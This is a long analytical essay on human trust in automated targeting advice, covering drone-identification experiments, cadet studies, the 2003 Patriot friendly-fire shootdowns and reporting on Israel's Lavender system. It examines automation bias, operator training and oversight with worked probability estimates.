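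People were more likely to change their answers when they were wrong or less confident. The percentages from the first experiment imply that they changed about 72% of their wrong answers and 53% of their right ones. Their initial confidence, on a scale of 100, was 49 for the answers they changed and 66 for those they kept despite disagreement. Confidence after changing was only 48, so it seems that many adopted the robot's answer because they doubted their own, without being convinced by it.

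The figures from the second experiment are not quite consistent. If people had changed right and wrong answers equally often, about 45% of their final answers would have been correct when the robot disagreed. Holbrook and colleagues report that people changed right answers less often, which should leave more than 45% correct, but they give 41.3%. Both results could hold only if first identifications were more than 75% accurate in the trials where the robot disagreed, well above the overall 65%.

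### Was this over-trust?

Participants over-trusted the robot, because a robot that is right half the time warrants no reliance. They didn't know how reliable it was, though, so it is less clear that they reasoned badly.

Let *p* be the probability that the person's first answer is right, and *q* the probability that the robot is right. If the two make their mistakes independently, the probability that the person is right when they disagree is

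**p(1 − q) ÷ [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]**

The first product covers cases in which the person is right and the robot wrong, and the last covers the reverse. For a person who is right 72% of the time, 100 trials work out as follows:

| Robot's accuracy | Person right, robot wrong | Robot right, person wrong | Chance the person is right in a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36 | 14 | 72% |
| 72% | 20 | 20 | 50% |
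| 80% | 14 | 22 | 39% |
| 95% | 4 | 27 | 12% |

When both kinds of error are equally bad, a person who disagrees with the robot should follow whichever of them is more likely to be right. A robot that is guessing gives the person no reason to change their answer. But if they believe the robot is right 80% of the time, they should switch, because its disagreement leaves their first answer with only a 39% chance of being right.

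Participants in the second experiment seem to have thought the robot was better at the task than they were. They rated its ability 3.78 out of 5 on average and their own 2.85, and those who rated it further above themselves changed their answers more often. They gave these ratings after the task, so some may have been justifying what they had already done. But the belief was reasonable, because a working computer can easily remember which of two marks appeared on a picture, and the researchers had presented the robot as a partner that could process such images.

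Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have realised the robot was faulty because it disagreed with them so often. But twelve trials were too few to tell, because a robot that guesses is only about one and a half times as likely to disagree six times in twelve as one that is right 80% of the time. The first few alerts were also too few for the Army's drone operators to tell.

The experiments also had no condition with a good robot. Suppose that people had treated one exactly as they treated the bad one in the first experiment:

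| Robot's real accuracy | Person ignores it | Person behaves as participants did | Person always follows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | 63% | 50% |
| 65% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| 80% | 72% | 80% | 80% |
| 95% | 72% | 88% | 95% |

The last three columns show how often the final answer would be right. Participants' same willingness to change their minds would lower accuracy by nine points with a useless robot and raise it by eight with one that is right 80% of the time. With a robot that is right 95% of the time, participants would have trusted it too little.

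*People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment in which participants had to pick out a terrorist from a group of people. Almost nobody chose person C without advice, but 35% did after learning that an AI had chosen C, while about two-thirds still chose someone else. Asked why, those who chose C said that they trusted AI, and some wrote that it could not be wrong. For someone who believes that, the formula gives a zero chance of being right when disagreeing with the AI.

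The results are still worrying because operators may also have to judge a machine without ever having seen it proved wrong. After a strike, people may never establish who was in the truck, and analysts who check AI-generated target lists in a war can face the same problem. People can't work out *q* without feedback, so somebody has to measure it and tell them, as researchers did with the combat identification aids for infantry.

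### From a changed identification to a missile

An operator who comes to believe that a target is hostile may still be right not to fire. Suppose that an operator who is right 72% of the time thinks that a target is civilian, and a machine that is right 80% of the time labels it hostile. If hostile and civilian targets are equally common, the chance that it is hostile is 61%. If a false engagement is ten times as bad as a missed one, the operator should fire only if that chance is at least 91%, and so should hold fire here even though the target is probably hostile.

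Participants had less reason to be so cautious because Holbrook and colleagues had told them that sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths. This made wrongly holding fire roughly as bad as wrongly firing, and participants' decisions about whether to fire missiles closely followed their identifications of the targets.

Even so, in both experiments people were more willing to give up an "enemy" identification than an "ally" one, and more willing to reverse a decision to fire a missile than a decision to hold fire. Wrong advice to hold fire was therefore more persuasive than wrong advice to kill. Holbrook and colleagues plausibly interpret this as reluctance to kill, even in a simulation. Their overall reversal rates probably overstate, then, how often a wrong "hostile" label would persuade someone to fire.

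The task was also a memory test presented as a drone scenario. Participants did not have to recognise a weapon or judge what anyone was doing, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that they were not trying to reproduce military targeting. The result still matters, but a drone operator with usable video can check the advice against the footage, while participants had to rely on memory.

### Australian cadets who ignored the labels

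*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* reports a 2024 experiment in which Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues showed a video to cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy, most of them in their third year. Each cadet played the gunner of a remotely controlled weapon protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. When a person appeared on the screen, the software could not fire, but the cadet could shoot by moving a crosshair and clicking.

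In one set of clips the person produced a rifle or a camera, and in the other a gun or a phone. The researchers also varied the person's clothing in the first set and gender in the second. Each clip had a correct text label, an incorrect one or none, and the labels resembled those from real image-recognition software. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. The researchers counted a decision as correct if the cadet shot someone with a rifle or gun, or spared someone with a camera or phone.

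The first 54 cadets saw clear video, and the labels had no significant effect. The researchers suspected that the objects were too easy to recognise, so they darkened and blurred the clips and tested another 27 cadets. The labels again had no significant effect:

| Label | Correct decisions, clear video | Correct decisions, blurred video |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| Incorrect | 75.9% | 72.2% |
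| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |

The percentages in the table almost certainly cover both sets of clips, although Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues present them as results for the rifle-and-camera clips alone. They average to exactly the 77.6% and 69.4% given for all clips, while only 61.1% and 49.0% of decisions about the rifle-and-camera clips were correct.

Cadets could watch the person for most of 20 seconds, and several complained that the clips felt too long and lacked urgency. Holbrook's participants could also take as long as they liked to decide, but the mark they needed disappeared after 650 milliseconds, so they could not use the extra time to examine it.

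The cadets could also notice the software's mistakes. Correct, incorrect and absent labels were about equally common, so roughly half the labels they saw were wrong. Many reported that they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake they noticed. Ignoring labels that are right only half the time is sensible, but the same distrust could be harmful with software that makes one visible mistake in a hundred.

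### How much the labels could have mattered

The labels could still have affected accuracy. Each percentage for the clear clips comes from about 216 decisions. If those decisions are treated as independent, a correct label could have raised accuracy by up to 11 points or lowered it by up to 5, compared with an incorrect label. For the blurred clips, with 108 decisions per label, the effect could have been anywhere from a gain of 9 points to a loss of 15. Reliably detecting a rise from 75% to 80% would have required about 1,100 decisions with each kind of label.

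The phone-and-gun clips also left little room for improvement, since cadets with clear video got about 94% of them right without much help. The label was on the screen from the start, so nobody recorded what the cadets thought before they saw it. If some cadets followed the labels and others reacted against them, the two effects could have cancelled out.

The cadets' own accounts hint that labels matter more when the picture is poor, but their decisions showed no such pattern. With clear video, 52% felt that a correct label had no effect on their decision, compared with 38% with blurred video.

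Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that some of the ethical concern about image-recognition software may be premature, and some of the optimism unfounded. This conclusion is a little too strong, given that the study had 81 cadets and its labels were wrong half the time. An earlier pilot study by the same group suggested that labels have some influence. The researchers recommend further experiments with busier scenes, less time and software that is right 80% of the time.

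### The person with the camera

The cadets' most serious mistakes had little to do with the labels. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the decisions. For a person in military clothing with an incorrect label, it gives these chances of being shot:

| What the person held | Clear video | Blurred video |
|---|---|---|
| Rifle | 94% | 87% |
| Camera | 68% | 80% |

Most cadets therefore shot the person with the camera. The researchers attribute this to the camera's unusual shape. They chose that camera because soldiers will meet unfamiliar objects in real wars. A correct label would hardly have helped, since even with one, the same model gives the person a 65% chance of being shot in the clear clips.

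This is hard to square with the researchers' claim that cadets hesitated to shoot. They write that cadets with clear video were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire but only 68.9% of the time when they should have fired. However, their figure groups the same results by what the cadets decided. On that reading, 96.1% of the decisions to hold fire and 68.9% of the decisions to shoot were right.

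The arithmetic supports this second reading. Half the people in the clips were armed, so under the researchers' reading overall accuracy should be 82.5%, the average of the two percentages. They report 77.6%. Under the second reading, the same figures imply that cadets shot in about 68% of the clips, and that almost exactly half the people were armed, as the design required. They also give the rates of both errors:

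| Error | Clear video | Blurred video |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless people shot | 41% | 52% |
| Armed people not shot | 3% | 8% |

The cadets were thus very ready to shoot. Blurring the video lowered their d′ from about 2.2 to 1.3, but their response criterion was low in both rounds. The mistake matters because the researchers recommend that detection software account for operators' hesitancy, and a designer who followed this advice might encourage operators who already fire too often to fire more.

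The briefing may have contributed to the errors. Cadets heard that the area was "known to be hostile" and that civilians there carried weapons, but also that they had to identify hostile intent before firing. The statements about danger resemble the warnings in the shooting experiments and on the Vincennes. But every cadet heard the same briefing, so nobody can tell how many would have spared the person with the camera after a more neutral one. The camera's odd shape may explain most of the errors by itself, since cadets rarely shot people holding phones in the clear clips.

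### Orders from a person, a robot and a computer

In *To Shoot or Not to Shoot?*, Camacho, Bolton and colleagues (2023) tested advice given as spoken orders. Five students, five officer trainees and four soldiers played a tank gunner who received orders from a person, a small humanoid robot and a computer voice. In each of 54 trials, they had up to 20 seconds to decide whether to fire at armed robots or drones. They knew that the orders might be wrong.

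Participants made the right decision 93% to 97% of the time, whoever gave the order. The students ignored the orders and fired when they saw fit, while the soldiers and trainees waited for the complete order. In one scenario the target was close to friendly troops, and trained participants held fire although the machine had ordered them to shoot. But some soldiers said aloud that they should not shoot and then shot anyway, which simple trust in the machine doesn't explain.

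The experiment had 14 participants and a very easy task, so it can't show which source of orders is safest. Camacho and colleagues also contradict themselves on workload, saying in one passage that it was lowest with the robot and in another that it was highest. At most, their pilot study suggests that people have little use for advice when they can see the answer for themselves, as in the Australian phone-and-gun clips.

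### Who follows wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for differences between people in a far larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer, but did not fire at anything. The adviser was described as either extensively tested or still in testing.

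Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one score. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest score, rose to 25% in the middle, and fell to 16% at the top. But very few people scored near the top, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

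The curve counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it shows openness to advice rather than automation bias. A more relevant result is that, among people who had done badly during practice, those with more AI experience used the advice better. When advice led these people to change a wrong answer to a right one or a right answer to a wrong one, the change was a correction about half the time for those with the least AI background and nearly 70% of the time for those with the most.

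People who were better at the task were also less likely to change their answers after AI advice. Those who had got every practice aircraft right did so 18% of the time, compared with over 25% of the time for those who had got none right. The formula predicts this, because a person with a higher *p* has less reason to defer to the AI.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original sample who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

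| Measure | West Point cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Right answers that wrong AI advice overturned (estimate) | 11% | 35% |

The last row divides the second row by the first to correct roughly for the public having fewer right answers that wrong advice could overturn. This assumes that people were as accurate in the experiment's easier rounds as they were during practice. With this correction, the cadets' advantage looks even larger.

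Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the cadets' results, but acknowledge that their experiment can't prove this. Cadets responded sensibly to the description of the adviser, changing their answers nearly twice as often when it was described as well tested. They also doubted more than the public did that AI is generally more accurate than people. But the cadets were much better at recognising aircraft, and five practice rounds measure skill too crudely for a statistical adjustment to remove that difference. They also took part three years after the public did, when AI was far more familiar.

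The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and concludes that participants rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. But the 45% seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Someone who identifies an aircraft correctly and keeps that answer after the AI confirms it has not rejected any advice. We therefore can't conclude from this figure that either group was averse to algorithms.

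Selecting operators by personality looks less promising than training them. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier work in which a general tendency to trust did not predict how much people relied on AI advice. Its first experiment tests whether the trust a person reports after one decision predicts whether they accept the next recommendation. For drone operators, this approach would mean tracking changes in trust during a shift instead of relying on a questionnaire at recruitment.

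### What would reconcile the results

The experiments disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The size of the effect seems to depend on what people had to go on:

| Participants | Evidence they saw | How wrong advice affected them |
|---|---|---|
| Holbrook's students | A mark shown for 0.65 seconds | Overturned about 53% of right answers |
| General public | An aircraft for several seconds, with a guide | Overturned about 35% |
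| West Point cadets | The same aircraft and guide | Overturned about 11% |
| Australian cadets | A person in a 20-second clip | No clear effect |

Holbrook's students gave up right answers about five times as often as the West Point cadets. Accuracy alone can't explain this, since the students were right 72% of the time and the cadets 77%. One likely reason is that the cadets had learned from practice rounds how accurate they were. Holbrook's participants received no such feedback, and those who were asked rated themselves well below the robot. The formula depends on what people believe about themselves as well as about the machine. Military training, motivation and the robot's repeated objections could also have contributed, since the experiments differed in all these ways.

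A single experiment could separate these explanations. It would use the same people and targets throughout, with clear and blurred video, and an adviser that is right 50%, 80% or 95% of the time. Some participants would receive feedback on their own accuracy, some on the adviser's, and some on neither. Each would record a first judgement before seeing the advice. If the formula describes people reasonably well, feedback should make them follow the 95% adviser more and the 50% adviser less. If participants still follow advice they know is no better than chance, it would be much easier to justify calling this "overtrust". The researchers would also need to count harmless people shot separately from hostile people spared. Separate counts would have prevented the confusion over the Australian cadets.

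The answer matters for supervising several drones, because dividing attention lowers an operator's accuracy. Suppose that the software is right 80% of the time. An operator who studies one video and is right 90% of the time has a 69% chance of being right when the two disagree, and should overrule the software. If the same operator glances at four videos and is right only 60% of the time, the chance falls to 27%, and the operator should accept the software's label. In practice, the software may fail on the same foggy pictures as the operator, which would change these numbers. The overloaded operator has good reason to rely on the software, but no longer catches any of its mistakes.

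## The Patriot friendly-fire incidents of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews relied on the Patriot air-defence system's software to tell missiles from aircraft. Patriots shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. The crews were making real decisions to engage, but they supervised missile launchers rather than a group of vehicles, and nobody deliberately varied the information they received, as an experiment would. However, the Army had told them a good deal about the system, mainly that they should trust it.

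### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, a set of launchers and a van in which two soldiers watch the screens. The radar tracks an object, and the computer classifies it, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The computer uses the object's flight path and other features, including whether the object answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. Several batteries report to a battalion headquarters.

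*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an engineering psychologist who has worked on Patriot and similar Army systems for more than 35 years, describes how operators control engagements. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, so a human is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is on the loop. Operators can also abort a missile in flight, but they have few other ways to influence an engagement in automatic mode.

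Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where no friendly aircraft fly. When Patriot first entered service in 1984, Army guidance ruled out using this mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through every step, so crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. According to Hawley, the apparent success made the Army complacent.

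In 2003 Patriot's job was again to stop ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. Batteries had no general role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Crews were watching for missiles among many friendly aircraft. In 30 days the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles, a ratio the panel rounded to 4,000 friends for every enemy.

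### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, is the fullest public account of the first incident. At 2.48 a.m. local time, the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet. Its flight path now matched the Patriot software's definition of an anti-radiation missile, so a Patriot screen showed the symbol for one heading straight for the battery. The aircraft didn't answer an IFF query, and the Patriot crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

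The Patriot's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a failed power supply, which set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery could query aircraft in Mode 4, an encrypted form of IFF, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used. British investigators counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, but loading them might have made no difference, since a transponder without power would presumably not have answered in Mode 1 either.

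The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the air traffic. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had covered generic threats, but not the particular threat from Iraq or how to recognise a false alarm.

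According to British investigators, the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. (MANPRINT is the US Army's programme for designing equipment around the people who use it.) The minute may have started when the symbol appeared and the ten seconds when the crew had finished their checks, but neither document explains its figure. The British figure probably deserves more weight because the investigators had the flight recorder and witness statements, whereas Hawley mentions the time in passing, in a remark about ballistic missiles.

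It is also unclear whether the human was in or on the loop. The British summary and the timeline of the incident in McCarthy's *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013) describe a crew that decided to launch. Hawley, however, traces both shootdowns to the Army's habit of running Patriot in automatic mode.

The two governments stressed different causes. US Central Command blamed the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). British investigators listed eight contributory factors, five of them on the Patriot side, and Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the ministry also spoke of "unique circumstances". The exact combination may have been unique, but the problems that contributed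 to it were already known. The Defense Science Board noted that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises before the war.

### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so batteries put their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but it couldn't fire until someone switched a launcher to "ready".

UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy pilot, had named Patriots as one of his main worries in his last e-mail home. On 2 April, White was flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk when radar interference produced a false track, which Patriot classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, and only their standby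 status had kept them from firing, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the target with its own seeker and found White's jet.

Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings, according to Ricks's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The published summary, as described in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, stated that two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures, but it explained neither point. Hawley gives more detail, but his accounts differ. In 2007 he too wrote that Patriot had misclassified the jet itself, whereas in his later account the battery fired at a target that didn't exist.

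Other crews also saw missiles that weren't there. A reporter quoted by the AI Incident Database described a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, bursting into a command post and shouting "Don't shoot!" as operators stared at their screens.

The standby order was a reasonable improvisation that let commanders hold back every launch at once. Its serious flaw was that they could not ready a launcher without also approving whatever the software had already selected. A supervisor who authorises a whole swarm's attacks with one click would have much the same problem.

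### Four failures, two different accidents

People usually tell the two incidents as one story about automation. The failures behind them overlap only partly:

| Failure | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | A real aircraft fitted a very broad definition of an anti-radiation missile | Interference created a false ballistic missile |
| Identification equipment | The aircraft's transponder was silent, and the battery had no Mode 1 codes | Not a cause in Hawley's account |
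| Isolation | No data link and only a relayed radio link to headquarters | The director did not know, or forgot, that the batteries were in automatic mode |
| Training | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system | The same training |

A working transponder would have saved the Tornado, because a Mode 4 reply would have prevented its classification as an anti-radiation missile. If the battery was firing at a false track when it hit White, a working transponder would not have saved him, since there was nothing at that position to answer a query. A narrower definition of anti-radiation missiles wouldn't have helped him either.

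A Patriot battery's isolation is harder to fix than a faulty transponder. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot, radar planes and Aegis ships did not share and match their tracks in the way people tended to assume. A battery could be "very much alone", and even its link to its own battalion was sometimes weak. Even if the crew that shot down the Tornado had been able to call headquarters directly, headquarters might not have known whether the aircraft was friendly.

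The panel also described a third incident, in which a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that a Patriot had targeted a third coalition aircraft, probably in this same incident.

### Why two in eleven is not an error rate

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war. Nine were against Iraqi missiles and two (18%) were against friendly aircraft. Major General Michael Vane, who was in charge of the Army's air-defence centre, found this unacceptable and asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate.

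The 18% is the share of US Patriot engagements in this war that hit friendly aircraft. It does not measure how often operators made mistakes, because it leaves out every harmless contact on which a crew held fire. The share also depends on how many missiles the enemy fired. If Iraq had fired ninety missiles at defended areas and Patriots had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have made up 2% of engagements, even though the operators had performed no better.

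| Compared with | Number | Two shootdowns as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements by US Patriots | 11 | 18% |
| Coalition sorties | about 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Possible sightings of friendly aircraft by Patriot radars | millions | about 1 in a million or less |
| Times a crew saw a friendly aircraft or a false track labelled as a missile | unknown | unknown |

The Defense Science Board cited the millions of possible sightings to explain why even a very rare failure could kill someone. Measuring the crews' errors against that figure would greatly understate how often they erred when they had a decision to make, because the computer presumably classified nearly all of those aircraft correctly and the soldiers had nothing to decide.

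The last row is the one that matters for supervision. Crews fired half the time if the software showed them a false missile only four times, but they caught 99% of its mistakes if it showed them 200. The technician's shouting suggests that there were more than two false missiles, but nobody has published the total. Even with that total, the rate would describe the crew together with their equipment, because a silent transponder or a missing data link makes the same operator's rate worse.

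Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened areas they were defending, so the rate of missed engagements was zero. According to Arms Control Today, crews did not engage six others because of where they were going to land. Eleven engagements are too few to estimate the long-run share of friendly fire precisely. If each had been independent, two friendly-fire events would be compatible with a share anywhere from 2% to 52%.

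### Did the crews trust Patriot too much?

Vane complained of an "absolute trust in automation", and Hawley diagnosed automation bias. But whether trust is excessive depends on how reliable the machine is, and the reliability of Patriot's labels varied. Among the targets that US units engaged, the label "ballistic missile" was right nine times in ten, while "anti-radiation missile" was wrong the only time a unit acted on it. These counts are very small and omit the labels that crews rejected, but they suggest that a blanket instruction to trust the system was bad advice, even if it suited the main task.

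Tests before the war had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but Hawley found that this information never reached operator training, so the crews had no means of judging the system's reliability. Laboratory experiments on identification aids suggest that people make better decisions to fire when they are told how reliable the aid is. It is hard to call the Patriot operators gullible when the Army had not told them this.

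A well-informed supervisor could have noticed that the Tornado's missing transponder reply was weaker evidence of a threat than it seemed. If only one coalition sortie in a thousand had a dead transponder, 41 friendly flights would have failed to reply during the war, compared with nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The supervisor could also have known that an air base lay nearby, that returning jets descend towards it, and that the battery lacked both Mode 1 codes and an air picture. Anti-radiation missiles usually come from aircraft, so the supervisor could have asked whether any Iraqi aircraft was in the air to launch one.

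With a full minute, the crew might have put that question to headquarters through the relay. They might also have waited, since British investigators thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. In the ten seconds they had, they could do little but accept or reject the label. Waiting was also frightening, because if the label was right, a missile was heading toward them.

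The director in the second incident made a different kind of mistake. On Hawley's account, the director ordered the launchers readied expecting the battery to wait for another command, not because they believed the track was genuine. The battery fired without waiting. Better knowledge of the system's mode would have prevented the launch, but more scepticism about how it labelled tracks might not have.

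An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director, on the grounds that there was enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and says both crews did what the Army had trained them to do. He is not neutral, because the Army had ignored a warning about automated air defence that he drafted in 1992, later published as Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*. But the British findings on training support him, as does the Army's own board, which criticised "rote drills" and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

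### What changed, and whether it worked

After White's death, the Air Force first took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required specific permission for every shot. Because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission, Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No Patriot fired again during the invasion, but under that restriction this doesn't show whether crews had become more careful. The consequences would have been serious if Iraq had launched more missiles.

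British commanders recommended two remedies that did not depend on anyone's vigilance. Every aircraft would complete an IFF check with a controller after take-off, and the Tornado's cockpit warning would respond to every kind of IFF failure. Either measure would probably have alerted the Tornado's crew that their IFF had failed.

The Army added more oversight to firing decisions and put incidents like those of 2003 into its training. Instructors now teach crews to question the system's classifications and show them how to check. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) calls for a deeper change, in which operators learn how the system works and practise on difficult cases instead of repeating routines. The Army also tried out having a larger command team, instead of the two soldiers in the van, decide whether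 to fire. It modelled this team on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser, although the team in the Vincennes's centre still made a shared mistake.

The best evidence on whether these changes worked comes from an Army test of new Patriot software and the new command team, for which soldiers trained in 2005 and 2006. Hawley's group took part as evaluators. Friendly-fire errors, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The soldiers had completed their training events without reaching the required standard, so the test can't show how well the new software and command team would work with competent crews, but it does show that introducing them was not enough. The request to release the software mostly left out the problems with operators and training.

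Ten years later Hawley reported that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. Training was not much longer than before, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a desktop course on difficult firing decisions that the Army has since developed. The course is closer to what Hawley's group asked for, but better decisions at a desk would still have to carry over to a real battery.

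None of this shows a measured reduction in friendly fire. A convincing test would mix real threats, false tracks and friendly aircraft with silent transponders, and would count both mistaken engagements and missed threats.

### Recent cases from the war with Iran

On 2 March 2026, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests a ground battery. But *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites people familiar with the matter as saying that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible.

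Toropin (2026) reported in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that another US aircraft shot down an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, after Iran had launched drones and missiles. The pilot ejected, and the investigation continues. No known official finding attributes a friendly-fire shootdown in 2025 or 2026 to a land-based air-defence crew. The Pentagon has replaced the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting", so anyone searching its future reports for such cases will need to use the new term.

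## Supervision of weapons in Gaza and Ukraine, and the rules that govern it

Patriot crews judged one contact at a time with a loaded launcher. In Gaza and Ukraine, people have also supervised weapons by checking names on a list well before an attack, or by launching drones that can then complete the attack, or even choose the target, on their own. These were real decisions about attacks, and at least one involved several drones. However, nobody deliberately varied the information the people received, and most of the evidence comes from armies, manufacturers and unnamed witnesses.

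### Three supervisory jobs

| Job | What the person knows | What the person can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a list of proposed targets | A name, perhaps a score, and any intelligence they open | The approval. After that, only planners, commanders or pilots can stop the attack |
| Guiding a drone that finishes its own attack | What the video showed when they chose the target | The attack, until the link fails or the final dive begins |
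| Releasing drones that choose targets in an area | The area, the type of target, and who seemed to be there before launch | Nothing, unless a working link lets them call the drones back |

The list reviewer and the drone pilot are both in the loop, while someone who releases drones into an area is out of the loop once they lose the link to the drones.

The information also goes out of date. Suppose that civilians enter a field at random, on average once every two hours. The chance that a civilian has arrived since anyone last looked is 15% if drones strike after 20 minutes, and 39% if they strike after an hour. This is a minor problem for a pilot who picks a target seconds before impact, but the information about a person on a target list may be days old, so somebody has to look again before the strike.

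### Lavender: the allegations and the replies

Most of what outsiders know about Lavender, an Israeli military system for finding suspected militants in Gaza, comes from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six unnamed intelligence officers told Abraham that the system had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said that in the first weeks of the war, officers could adopt its lists without examining the intelligence behind them.

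One of the officers said they personally spent about "20 seconds" on each person, normally just to make sure that the target was a man. The officers also said that about 10% of Lavender's marks were wrong. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* quotes another witness, from the Guardian's report, who claimed to have had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The Guardian's witnesses said that before October 2023, several people discussed each target and a legal adviser signed it off.

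Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, describe how Lavender is thought to work. The program starts from records of a few confirmed militants and looks for similar patterns in the data on everyone else. It then gives each person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and everyone above a threshold becomes a potential target. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), officers set the threshold.

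A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a "target machine" very similar to Lavender. Its examples of signs that might raise a person's score include sharing a chat group with a suspect and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. If Lavender uses such signs, they probably became much less informative once the war had driven most people in Gaza from their homes.

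The IDF (Israel Defense Forces) told the Guardian in April 2024 that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and said its directives require analysts to check every target independently. The denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 presentation in which Unit 8200's head of AI described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that rated people by their likely links to militants. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology.

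*'NAZA'* (Abraham and Szor, 2026), a documentary based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, revived the dispute in September 2026. The directors kept all the soldiers anonymous. The IDF replied that nobody could verify whether the witnesses had served, and that only people select and approve strikes. Two weeks later, i24NEWS (*IDF*, 2026) quoted a military official as saying that targeting has seven stages and that the witnesses had all worked in the first.

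The seven-stage reply is a fair objection to claims about how commanders approved strikes, but a weaker one to claims about how carefully anyone checked identities. According to the military's fuller rebuttal, reported by Ben Kimon (2026) in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, authorised intelligence officers identify the targets, other specialists plan the strikes and commanders decide. If so, the intelligence officers are the ones who should know how thorough the identification was.

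Both sides therefore agree that people approved the targets, and mainly disagree about how much those people checked. The military does not appear to have published review times or the share of marks that analysts rejected. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the claims without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military used Lavender, or how much other intelligence it combined with the scores.

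### What the 10% leaves out

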